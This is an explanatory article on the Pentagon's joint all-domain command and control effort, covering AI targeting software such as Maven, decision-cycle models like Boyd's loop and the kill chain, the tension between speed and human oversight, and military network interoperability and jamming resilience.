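# Joint all-domain command and control and the use of AI to speed up military decisions

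## What joint all-domain command and control is

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Defense Department's long-term concept for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across its armed services and those of its allies, so that commanders can decide and act faster than an opponent. The department started the effort in 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) and added "Combined" in 2023 to refer to allies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to the concept. AI software would sort incoming reports, pick out likely targets and recommend a weapon or a plan. CJADC2 is an idea about how to buy and use equipment rather than a piece of equipment, and officials have struggled to define it since the effort began.

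### The basic terms

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people and systems that make it possible. In *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, Air Force colonel Frederick Coleman (2022) defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. The person giving the instruction may have no authority of their own. For example, a controller who directs fighters toward an intruder does so on behalf of a commander elsewhere.

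Battle management is the part of C2 closest to the fighting. Coleman's example is a controller deciding where to send the next fighters when several areas need support at once. Writing the order that assigns missions to aircraft across a theater of war is also C2, but it is not battle management, and software for the two jobs has very different requirements. Coleman complained that the common military label "BMC2" (battle management command and control) blurs the distinction.

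A domain is one of the five areas in which forces operate: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Joint" means involving more than one US service, and "combined" means involving foreign forces.

The American system also separates the people who prepare forces from the people who use them. The armed services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) organize, train and equip units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a guide for members of Congress. Combatant commands carry out operations. As of April 2025 there were eleven, seven responsible for a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, and four for a worldwide task, such as transport. Orders run from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commander. Congress clarified this chain of command in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) recounts that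 many observers had blamed confusion over who was in charge for failures such as the attempted rescue of American hostages in Iran.

The split matters for JADC2 because each service buys radios, radars and software with its own units in mind, and a combatant commander then has to fight using the mixture.

### The problem the Pentagon described

By the late 2010s, each service had developed its own tactical network, and the Army's could not interface with the Navy's or the Air Force's, as the congressional analyst John Hoehn explained in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Land, air and maritime commanders also wrote separate plans from the combatant commander's intent, with few computer tools, and their staffs often coordinated the plans by telephone.

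Under the joint doctrine that Hoehn cited, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours in advance. This figure doesn't measure how long a strike takes once a target appears. Defense officials argued that a future war might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds.

The old arrangement was also vulnerable because it relied on a few expensive aircraft, such as the E-3 AWACS and the E-8 JSTARS, to watch the battlefield and send information to a central command post. China and Russia had spent about twenty years studying how the United States fights, and they acquired long-range missiles, advanced air defenses, cyber weapons and electronic warfare equipment such as jammers. China's modernization in particular raised the risk to tankers, spy planes and command aircraft. The Pentagon therefore considered its C2 both too slow and too easy for a capable enemy to disrupt, and making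 it faster would not necessarily make it harder to disrupt.

Much of the delay inside the operations centers came from what the military calls "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts read data from several systems on several displays, package it and enter it by hand into yet another system. *Defense Command and Control* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the practice. It was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Analysts move the data by hand because it may carry different levels of classification or come in formats that do not match. A better radio would solve neither problem. AI tools cannot sort through the data as long as it stays in separate systems.

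For example, planners at Central Command, which covers most of the Middle East, used to collect information from operational and logistics planners and combine it in documents and slide decks to judge whether a proposed plan was feasible. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office then integrated two large data systems, so a user can now immediately see a plan's likely supply problems and adjust it on the spot. Some other combatant commands have adopted the same capability.

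At a conference in September 2019, Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect for its part of the work, compared the finished system to Uber, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Want to Understand MDC2?* (2019). Uber tracks where its riders and drivers are, and its algorithm matches them by distance, travel time, number of passengers and other variables, then gives the driver directions. In the military version, a target takes the place of the rider, and the software searches for the aircraft, ship, missile battery or cyber unit best placed to deal with it.

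The Uber comparison explains the matching step well but leaves out most of the hard parts. Riders report their positions accurately because they want to be found, whereas a military target hides and may be a decoy. Uber also works over cellular and Wi-Fi networks that nobody is trying to jam. Dunlap conceded at the same event that the military could not guarantee that its networks would always be impenetrable and would have to recover from intrusions.

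### From 2019 to the "minimum viable capability"

The Air Force's chief of staff, General David Goldfein, championed a forerunner called "multi-domain command and control". The Defense Department outlined the broader JADC2 goals in 2019. The first exercise took place in Florida that December, against a simulated cruise missile threat. Fighter jets, a Navy destroyer, an Army radar, a mobile artillery system and commercial sensors shared data in real time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022). In January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense chartered a cross-functional team from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands to coordinate the work.

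Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin approved a strategy for joint all-domain command and control in 2021, and an unclassified summary became public almost a year later, C4ISRNet (2022) reported. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the purpose as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making". The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and combining data from every domain. "Make sense" means using that data to understand what is happening and what the enemy may do next, with AI speeding up the process. "Act" means making a decision and communicating it to the forces.

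Under that strategy, the department would "overlay" the services' own C2 programs rather than replace them, leaving the services to build while the cross-functional team tried to combine the results. The department also expected the network to fail at times, and wanted subordinate commanders trained to carry on from their understanding of a senior commander's intent when communications broke down.

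The Pentagon added the extra "C" to JADC2 in 2023. Margie Palmieri, its deputy chief digital and AI officer, said that the ability to share data with allies had to be "baked into all of our solutions". Demarest (2023) pointed out in *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials* that the Army and Air Force had already used the longer name in a two-year agreement in 2020.

On February 21, 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". In software development, the phrase means the smallest version that does useful work. The capability combined software applications, data integration and ways of operating across domains, and teams put it together in six months, according to Clark (2024), in *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*. It grew out of the Global Information Dominance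 Experiments, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was running on a 90-day cycle, as Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*. Hicks said the capability was extremely reliable and passed data with little delay, but citing security, she would not say where it was or what it was for. Outsiders therefore could not check her claim, which applied only to a first working version and not to the whole department.

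### What officials say it is, and what they dropped

In the early years, the Pentagon promoted the concept with the slogan "every sensor to every shooter", where a shooter is anything that can attack a target. As late as March 2022, the official article *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022) described a system to connect "any sensor to any shooter in any domain". Three years later, a senior Air Force official told GAO that the idea was now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful.

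One official's remark is weak evidence by itself, but the cross-functional team's briefings also came to describe CJADC2 as not "primarily sensor-to-shooter", and GAO's definition covers only "selected" US assets. The narrower aim is understandable, because full command and control of a contested battlespace means linking hundreds of critical systems, many of which contractors built to proprietary designs. Even so, *Connecting the battlefield*, an Army article (Mills and Rosario, 2026), still describes connecting "all U.S. military assets" into a single network.

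The concept that replaced the slogan is harder to define, and officials have done so partly by listing what it is not. The team's briefings from 2020 to 2024 describe CJADC2 as an ability to connect sensors and data to decision-makers at every level, and also as "the art and science of decision-making". According to the briefings, it is not a program of record (a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the defense budget), a single box, platform or system, or a concept with one defined end-state. Hicks called it "a fusion of concepts, technologies, policies, tools, and talent" in a speech quoted by ExecutiveGov (2024).

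Some of this is too vague to be much help to someone deciding what to buy. The briefings call CJADC2 a "warfighting function", but US doctrine lists command and control rather than CJADC2 among its seven joint functions. The concept also has no end-state at which it would be complete, and GAO has criticized the department for lacking a way to measure progress.

### The October 2024 requirements

The most concrete definition so far is the Pentagon's initial capabilities document, which the cross-functional team completed in October 2024. It covers four required capabilities, each with three functions. The table restates GAO's summary of them in plainer words.

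| Required capability | What systems should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Know what is happening in all domains | 1. Take in, process, store, analyze and display data moving between the intelligence agencies and the military. <br>2. Estimate the people available across an area of operations and flag any gap from the number needed. <br>3. Keep track of targets over time and from one domain to another. |
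| Plan operations, including the choice of targets | 4. Bring the actions of the whole joint force together for decision-makers. <br>5. Generate courses of action (candidate plans) and select the best. <br>6. Fit plans and actions to those of higher headquarters and other commanders. |
| Direct forces | 7. Distribute control among subordinate forces and manage permissions, such as rules of engagement. <br>8. Send subordinates and partners mission-type orders, which give the goal and leave the method to them. <br>9. Monitor whether operations are achieving their objectives. |
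| Operate with allies and partners | 10. Share data with them smoothly. <br>11. Include what their forces can do in plans and recommendations. <br>12. Inform and direct their commands and forces. |

Most of the twelve functions concern the staff work around a strike, such as counting people, reconciling plans and tracking who has permission to do what. None directly links a sensor to a weapon. Functions 7 and 8 move control to lower levels of command, in line with the strategy's assumption that links to headquarters will fail.

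Function 5 is the most directly relevant to AI. Producing candidate plans is ordinary decision support, in which software proposes plans for a person to choose from. Selecting the best plan goes beyond that, and the wording does not specify whether the officer or the software does it.

Officials in the military departments told GAO that they supported the document. It gives them general guidance about which capabilities to pursue, but it does not specify a product or which department's system the others should adopt.

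### The programs underneath

Those choices remain largely with the services, and their three main contributions differ in kind. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System began as a replacement for the JSTARS aircraft and became a digital network for spreading C2 across many locations. It is now part of a wider Department of the Air Force Battle Network. The Army's Project Convergence is a series of experiments and demonstrations that combines new technology from several services and allied countries in the field. Brigadier General Zachary Miller, quoted in The Watch (2026), said it brings "every single war-fighting system we have together in one place". The Navy's Project Overmatch, which began in October 2020, develops the networks, data architecture and analytic tools to link ships with one another and with Army and Air Force units.

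Combatant commands have their own projects. Indo-Pacific Command worked with the Pentagon's research and engineering office on the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders tools for planning strikes and a shared picture of targets. An Air Force office was due to take the lead on the network in October 2025, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader*.

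Any of these can succeed, fail or lose its funding without determining whether CJADC2 survives as a concept. The distinction has become more important as software developed under the concept turns into formal programs. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond 'fragmented'* (2026) reports that the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System a program of record in March 2026. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command. The budget documents for fiscal 2027 still describe the joint C2 tools in use as "fragmented deployments". The Army is also fielding a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that III Armored Corps at Fort Hood had become the first unit to give up an older network for the prototype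 under a consolidated fielding process.

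## The decision cycle and what it means to compress it

The Pentagon wants CJADC2 to shorten the decision cycle, the repeated sequence from observing a situation to acting on it and observing the result. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with his statement. The value of such a gain depends on the process, because military writers use "decision cycle" for processes that last from seconds to several days.

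### Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop

The best-known model of the decision cycle comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel who set out most of his ideas in briefings and published almost nothing. In it, a combatant observes the surroundings and the enemy, orients by forming a mental picture of what is happening, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the combatant has to observe again.

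Boyd started from air combat. In the Korean War, the MiG-15 could climb and accelerate faster than the American F-86 and had a better sustained turn rate. But American pilots shot down about ten opponents for each loss, according to *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual. *Being Faster* attributes this to two less obvious advantages. Powered hydraulic controls let the F-86 switch from one maneuver to another more quickly, and a bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view. American pilots therefore drew the MiGs into a series of maneuvers and used the time they gained at each change to get into a better position. A kill ratio also reflects training and the accuracy of pilots' claims, so it can't show how much the quick changes contributed.

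Boyd extended the idea to war in general in "Patterns of Conflict", the first briefing in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. He advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", getting inside the adversary's loop, to cause confusion. If a threatening situation keeps changing, the enemy cannot form an accurate mental picture of it, and even a prompt decision responds to circumstances that have already passed.

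In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last known printed version dates from May 1987, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort. Orientation consists of people's images of the world, which come from heredity, culture, past experience and current circumstances. These images affect what people notice, which options they consider and how they act. Orientation matters because a commander whose image is wrong can go through the decision loop quickly and make things worse each time.

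*Speed versus Quickness*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's work, illustrates the point with two opposing sides. Side B completes its loops faster but moves in the wrong direction, which helps side A, and A controls the pace of events. The article argues that Boyd would have said A had the quicker loop. B might still recover if A failed to press its advantage, so raw speed has some value.

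Unlike the usual ring of four boxes, Boyd's own June 1995 sketch of the loop puts orientation at the center, with paths running straight from it to observation and action, as Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes. An experienced crew that recognizes a situation can therefore act without stopping to make an explicit decision. This speed comes from training and shared experience, and a faster network does little to provide it.

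*Organic Design* opens with Boyd's complaint that the military responded to failures, such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, by adding more sensors, computers, satellites and fusion centers, all tied into one giant system. He wanted commanders and subordinates to have enough shared experience to understand one another with few words, which would save time. The JADC2 strategy's "sense, make sense, act" follows a similar sequence to the loop, but much of the program looks like the approach he criticized. Its plan for subordinates to keep acting on a commander's intent when communications fail is closer to what he wanted.

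Army major Robert Polk found in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most of the services had adopted Boyd's four steps simply to help describe command and control, while the Marine Corps had accepted his fuller theory.

### The kill chain

The kill chain covers something narrower, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the effect. The usual American version is "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". It grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines the steps roughly as follows:

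1. Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: sensors confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for an attack.
3. Track: sensors follow it continuously. If they lose it, the staff may have to repeat the fix step or even start again.
4. Target: the staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the damage to civilians and their property, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
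5. Engage: the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator.
6. Assess: sensors collect evidence of the result, and the staff may recommend another attack.

The fourth step can take the longest because it has the most requirements to satisfy, including most of the legal checks. The Air Force suggests doing some steps at the same time and doing as much as possible before any target appears. For example, planners can put aircraft on call and decide in advance, when they have more time, which targets matter most and what risks are acceptable.

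The same doctrine warns that compressing the cycle brings "increased risk", because staffs have less time to coordinate. Forces may hit their own side or civilians, attack the same target twice or use an unsuitable munition. Commanders have to weigh those risks against the risk that the target will escape or attack first.

A kill chain can also carry out a bad plan quickly. It starts from priorities that someone has already set, and the doctrine warns that staffs absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". In Boyd's terms, they would be acting faster without orienting any better.

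Fast kill chains predate the current AI software. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, commanders could redirect a U-2 spy plane in flight, send its imagery to California for analysis and forward the results to an operations center in Italy. Staff there decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft waiting near the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes, and that General John Jumper wanted to reduce it to "single-digit minutes". Brigadier General David Deptula, who had commanded patrols over northern Iraq, said the challenge was to make such a specialized capability the norm.

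### The air tasking cycle

The slowest of the three models is the air tasking cycle, which produces the daily order assigning missions to aircraft across a theater. It has six stages, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016). Commanders set objectives, and planners develop targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, and issue the order. Units then plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. The order normally covers 24 hours, but developing it usually takes 44 to 96 hours.

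Ground crews need some of that time to prepare aircraft, and aircrews need some to plan their missions. Some bombers also fly in from distant bases, and software can't shorten those flights. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* nonetheless suggests that AI decision-support systems could allow the military to revisit the "decades-old 72-hour timeline" for planning daily flights. The main obstacle is access to data, much of which exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets the units designed themselves.

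While the current order is under way, the operations center handles unexpected targets through the kill chain, sometimes within minutes. A headquarters can therefore run a planning cycle that takes days and a kill chain that takes a few minutes at the same time, so a claim to have shortened "the decision cycle" could refer to either.

### Three kinds of speed

"Faster" is ambiguous too. It can mean lower latency (the time one item takes to pass through a process) or higher throughput (the number of items the process handles in a given time). It can also mean a quicker tempo than the opponent's, which depends on how fast both sides act.

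The air tasking cycle shows how far latency and throughput can differ. A headquarters usually has at least five orders in progress, with one at the strategy stage, one in detailed planning, one in production, one in execution and one under assessment. It can issue an order every day even though each order takes several days. In a steady process, the number of items in progress equals the rate at which they finish multiplied by the time each one takes. If five orders are in progress and one finishes each day, each order takes about five days. That includes a day for assessment, which often takes longer in practice. Hiring enough planners to produce two orders a day would double the throughput, but the information behind each order would be just as old.

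A made-up example shows how the three kinds differ. Suppose a targeting cell takes 60 minutes to process each target and finishes ten an hour, while the enemy takes 60 minutes to react to an attack.

| Change | Minutes per target | Targets per hour | Enemy's reaction time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Software halves the processing time, but sensors still find only ten targets an hour and the enemy halves its reaction time too | 30 | 10 | 30 |
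| A second cell joins, and sensors find twice as many targets | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Jamming doubles the enemy's reaction time | 60 | 10 | 120 |

The software improves only latency, the second cell improves only throughput, and the jamming improves only relative tempo.

Published figures for the Maven Smart System mix these kinds of speed. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in satellite imagery, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. That "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in 2024, and by then the corps could do it in under one minute, C4ISRNET reported. This is a large cut in latency, but the 743 minutes came from a first attempt and was slow compared with Kosovo.

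Army leaders have a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes as "choosing and dismissing targets". This goal concerns throughput, as do the counts of targets struck per day in the 2026 war with Iran. It averages one decision every 3.6 seconds, but 20 people working separately could meet it while spending 72 seconds on each decision. Probasco also found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large saving in labor, but it doesn't by itself mean that anyone decided faster.

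None of these figures includes the enemy's speed. In the 1982 Falklands War, bad weather, difficult ground and a shortage of transport slowed the British Army, whose soldiers carried much of their equipment on their backs. The Marine Corps manual argues that the British still had the advantage in speed because the Argentines hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. An army can also gain relative speed by slowing its opponent.

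Acting sooner is not always better, even against a slower enemy. An ambush works only if the enemy has time to walk into it, and defenders who counterattack too early may push back attackers they could have surrounded. The manual quotes General George Patton's distinction between speed and haste. By haste he meant attacking without reconnaissance or artillery support, which gets troops into action sooner but makes the attack take longer to complete.

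### The limit set by human analysis

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before such technology, people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and about 3% analyzing it. He is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His figures are a spoken estimate rather than a measurement, but they are useful for working out what faster data gathering can achieve.

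If the original total is 100 units of time, gathering takes 97 and analysis takes 3. Software that makes gathering ten times faster cuts the 97 units to 9.7 and the total to 12.7. The whole job is then only about 7.9 times faster, because analysis still takes 3 units. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. When gathering becomes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is 100 / (97/*k* + 3).

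| Gathering becomes | Total time | Overall speed-up | Share spent on analysis | Time saved by then halving the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 100 | 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 times faster | 12.7 | 7.9 | 24% | 12% |
| 100 times faster | 3.97 | 25 | 76% | 38% |
| Instant | 3 | 33 | 100% | 50% |

Even if gathering information took no time, the job would be only about 33 times faster, and any further gain would have to come from shortening the human analysis. The 743-fold improvement in Scarlet Dragon is consistent with this limit, because a target pass moves data from one system to another and need not include the analysis.

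The last column of the table shows why speed and oversight come into conflict. Under the old arrangement, rushing the analysts would have saved almost nothing. Once software gathers data a hundred times faster, halving the analysts' time cuts the remaining delay by more than a third. As software speeds up the other steps, a commander can save a larger share of the remaining time by shortening the analysis or giving part of it to a machine. Some of that analysis is routine, such as counting vehicles in an image, but some requires the judgment that catches mistakes.

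Commanders could also use some of the saved time for more analysis. If gathering were ten times faster, analysts could triple their time from 3 units to 9 and still finish in 18.7 units, more than five times as fast as before. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigor, which is possible on these figures if staffs actually keep the time for review.

The calculation assumes that the steps run one after another and that the amount of analysis stays fixed, but neither has to be true. More data can require more analysis, especially when it is ambiguous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* observed in 2002 that such data "stretches out the targeting decision". Analysts can also start on the first reports while software collects the rest, which shortens the wait for a decision, though the wait still cannot fall below the 3 units that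 the analysis takes.

Throughput is easier to raise without rushing anyone, because ten teams working on separate targets can make ten times as many decisions as one team and give each decision as much thought. Speed and oversight therefore conflict most when commanders want a single decision sooner. But extra teams need trained analysts, and hiring them would give up some of the savings that made a cell of 20 people attractive.

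## Connecting sensors, commanders and weapons over a network under attack

Faster analysis only helps if reports reach the analysts and orders reach the weapon crews. The services' radios often can't exchange data even without interference, and a capable enemy would jam the links, break into them and attack the equipment that carries them. Making the systems compatible can also weaken security, because an intruder can reach more of them through a shared network.

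### From a radar to a gun crew

In an Air Force demonstration that Hoehn describes, an Army howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile. A shot like that depends on a chain of messages, which would run roughly as follows:

1. A radar on an aircraft, ship or truck detects the missile, and its computer estimates the missile's position, speed and heading, which together make up a "track". A satellite may give the first warning.
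2. The radar's crew share the track over a datalink, a radio network that carries short, standardized messages between machines. Link 16 is one example.
3. If the howitzer's unit uses a different radio network, a gateway picks up the message, translates it and sends it out again. The Air Force carries one such gateway, the Battlefield Airborne Communications Node, on its E-11 aircraft.
4. A processing node, which is a computer in a vehicle, command post or data center, compares the track with other reports and works out which weapons could reach the missile in time.
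5. A commander, or an officer acting for the commander, chooses a weapon and approves the shot.
6. The order travels back to the howitzer crew, who need fresh tracks until the moment they fire.

A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds, so a single report of its position soon becomes useless. The radar has to keep sending updates while the commander decides. If messages have only one route through the network, an enemy can stop them by breaking a single radio link.

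### Why radios fail to work together

To pass a track, two radios need a common frequency band and a common waveform, which is the way a radio turns data into a signal. Many military radios also jump rapidly between frequencies to avoid jamming, so both ends have to follow the same pattern of jumps. Both radios need compatible encryption and the right keys. The computers behind them have to use the same message format, so that, for example, both read the altitude from the same part of the message.

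A common radio standard lets systems receive each other's signals, but they also need a common data standard to interpret those signals the same way. If one system sends altitudes in feet and another reads them as meters, a missile at 3,000 feet appears at 3,000 meters even though the signal arrived intact. A common data standard prevents that mistake, but it doesn't help if the signal is never received.

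According to Hoehn, the Pentagon spent more than a decade pursuing interoperability mainly through radio standards before JADC2's planners turned to data standards. The Department of Defense's 2022 strategy summary calls for a minimum set of labels on all data and for standard interfaces between systems. Two months before the summary appeared, Hoehn worried that the planners might be neglecting the radios themselves, the amount of data the network would have to carry, and enemy interference with the network. The summary addresses enemy interference but gives no figures for the amount of data.

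### Gateways, new radios and software

The Congressional Research Service compares three ways to connect incompatible equipment. The cheapest and quickest is probably to buy more gateways, since engineers can add one to an existing aircraft, ship or vehicle without changing other units' radios. But a gateway may not retransmit on the most advanced, best-protected waveforms, so a message that leaves a fighter on a jam-resistant link can end up on one that is easy to jam. Two units connected by a single gateway also lose contact if the enemy destroys it.

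The Pentagon could choose one new set of communications equipment and require every service to buy it. Designers could then build in data sharing and security from the start. But replacing an entire military's radios is expensive and tends to run late, as the Joint Tactical Radio System did before its cancellation in 2011, and the enemy can improve its jammers in the meantime.

A third approach leaves the hardware in place and uses software to build a network for the units in a particular operation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, developed a tool called STITCHES that automatically writes the code to connect two systems without changing their existing software. DARPA has also worked on AI-generated software meant to connect different types of radios within an hour. This is the most flexible option, but in 2022 Hoehn considered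 it the least mature. Secrecy rules can still prevent connected systems from sharing data, and a radio's electronics limit what software can make it do.

The Pentagon can combine these approaches, for instance by using gateways while it develops something better. Gateways are a sensible first step because they work with equipment that units already own, whereas a new radio helps only the units that have received it.

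### Throughput, latency and resistance to jamming

Even fully compatible radios have to balance throughput, latency and resilience (here, the ability to maintain a signal despite jamming or natural interference). Favoring one may weaken the other two. Satellite images need high throughput. A missile track is a small message, but it needs low latency. An order to withdraw is also small and could arrive a few seconds late without much harm, but it needs resilience because it has to get through.

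A basic formula from information theory shows what jamming does to throughput:

maximum data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Suppose a radio channel is 10 megahertz wide and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise. The maximum rate is 10 million × log₂(16), or 40 megabits per second. If a jammer adds so much noise that the signal is only a tenth as strong as the noise, the maximum falls to about 1.4 megabits per second. That is too slow for a video feed that needs 5 megabits per second, but in theory the link could still carry more than a thousand 1,000-bit target reports a second. Real radios fall short of these maximums, and they only get close if they can switch to a slower signal that better withstands noise.

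Making a network more resilient can also add latency. A radio can spread the pieces of a message over half a second, so that a short burst of jamming destroys only a few of them and the receiver can still reconstruct the message. But the receiver then has to wait half a second to get all of it.

Engineers face the same compromise when choosing between whole systems. Hoehn notes that 5G, the current generation of mobile phone technology, offers high throughput and low latency, but that it was unclear how it would behave under enemy jamming. A Pentagon research effort called Fully Networked Command, Control and Communications appeared to offer resilience and high data rates, but it relied on satellites, which add delay.

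That delay depends mostly on the satellite's height. The US military has traditionally used satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,800 kilometers up, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth, so an antenna can keep pointing at it. A radio signal travels at the speed of light, roughly 300,000 kilometers per second, so the trip up and down takes 71,600 / 300,000, or about 0.24 seconds. The table compares this delay with that of a satellite at 550 kilometers, a typical height for a low-orbit internet satellite, assuming both satellites are directly overhead.

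| Satellite's height | Up and down | Question and reply | Distance a 250 m/s missile flies during one trip up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,800 km | 0.24 seconds | 0.48 seconds | 60 meters |
| 550 km | 0.004 seconds | 0.007 seconds | 0.9 meters |

These are minimum figures, since encryption, gateways and queues of other messages all add time. The difference hardly matters for many purposes, such as a planner's request for supply data, but delay is a bigger problem when a machine has to respond continuously, as when someone steers a robotic vehicle from far away. The drawback of low orbits is that each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the ground antenna has to keep switching to another one, and the satellite operator needs many of them.

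### Processing at the edge, and losing contact

Units with a poor link can send less data over it. In "edge" processing, a computer analyzes data at the radio or sensor rather than in a distant data center. A drone's computer could find a tank in its video and transmit only the tank's type, location and time, which would fit through the jammed channel in the example above. But headquarters would receive the computer's conclusion without the video, and would have less chance of catching a mistake. The computers also need power and cooling in places where both are scarce.

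When a link fails completely, Army units follow a PACE plan, switching from their primary means of communication to an alternate, then to a contingency and finally to an emergency system. A unit might go from satellite to cellular to a slow long-range radio, losing throughput at each change. If nothing works, its commander acts on the senior commander's intent.

A commander who is cut off also needs permission to act. The Department of Defense strategy proposes "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, meaning that a commander would know in advance which events allow which actions. It also calls for staffs to train with their sensors and communications badly impaired or disabled. Authorities written in advance can't cover every situation, though, and two units that have lost contact may both fire at the same target.

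### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype is the best current test of these ideas. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. The application layer holds soldiers' tools, such as maps and planning software. The data layer gives those tools a common source of information. The infrastructure layer provides computing and storage, with or without a cloud connection, and the transport layer moves data by radio, satellite and other links. In principle, the Army can replace a radio without rewriting the planning software.

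The Army began with two versions of its next-generation command and control system. Anduril, a defense technology company, led the one for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin built the other for the 25th Infantry Division. Within a year, the Army had an interoperability problem between two prototypes in its own service. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Williams (2026) reported in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* that the Army hoped to synchronize the two divisions' systems by the end of the year. The applications still come from many companies. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army awarded nine of them contracts worth $93.6 million in October.

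Early results were encouraging. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* cites an officer who said that simulated jamming in one exercise cut a unit's connection to its brigade and division, and that the data feeds updated in both directions when the jamming ended. Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech* reports that in another exercise, at Fort Carson, the network rerouted data so well that the Army had to disable some features to test it properly. The Army's own evaluators studied an exercise held in January and February 2026 and, according to GAO's summary of their report, found the transport layer resilient and effective but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They deferred testing how the data layer and the cloud would work together over failing links.

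The Army attacked the network much harder in May, in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The opposing force did best when it weakened the links without cutting them. When soldiers completely lost a connection, they suspected jamming and turned on their detection equipment. When a connection only became unreliable, they tended to blame their own equipment and waste time trying to repair it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, wanted to leave them unsure whether they were being jammed.

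This finding is serious for a network that adapts automatically, because a system that slows down instead of failing keeps some messages moving but can also hide the attack. The Army is developing algorithms to tell jamming from an ordinary fault. Major General Patrick Ellis, the 4th Infantry Division's commander, said, "We're not going to tech our way out of this problem," and also wanted soldiers to respond by moving to higher ground or different terrain.

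Some of the jamming in May was simulated. Rules against interfering with civilian signals prevented the Army from actually jamming GPS. Feeney (2026) explains in *Emulating the invisible threat* that engineers imitated the effect of jamming on low-orbit satellite and cellular links by installing a small device in the cables of tactical vehicles. The soldiers still lost their connections and had to find others. Reports of units overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The device tests what happens after a link fails, but it provides little evidence of how much real jamming the antenna and waveform can withstand.

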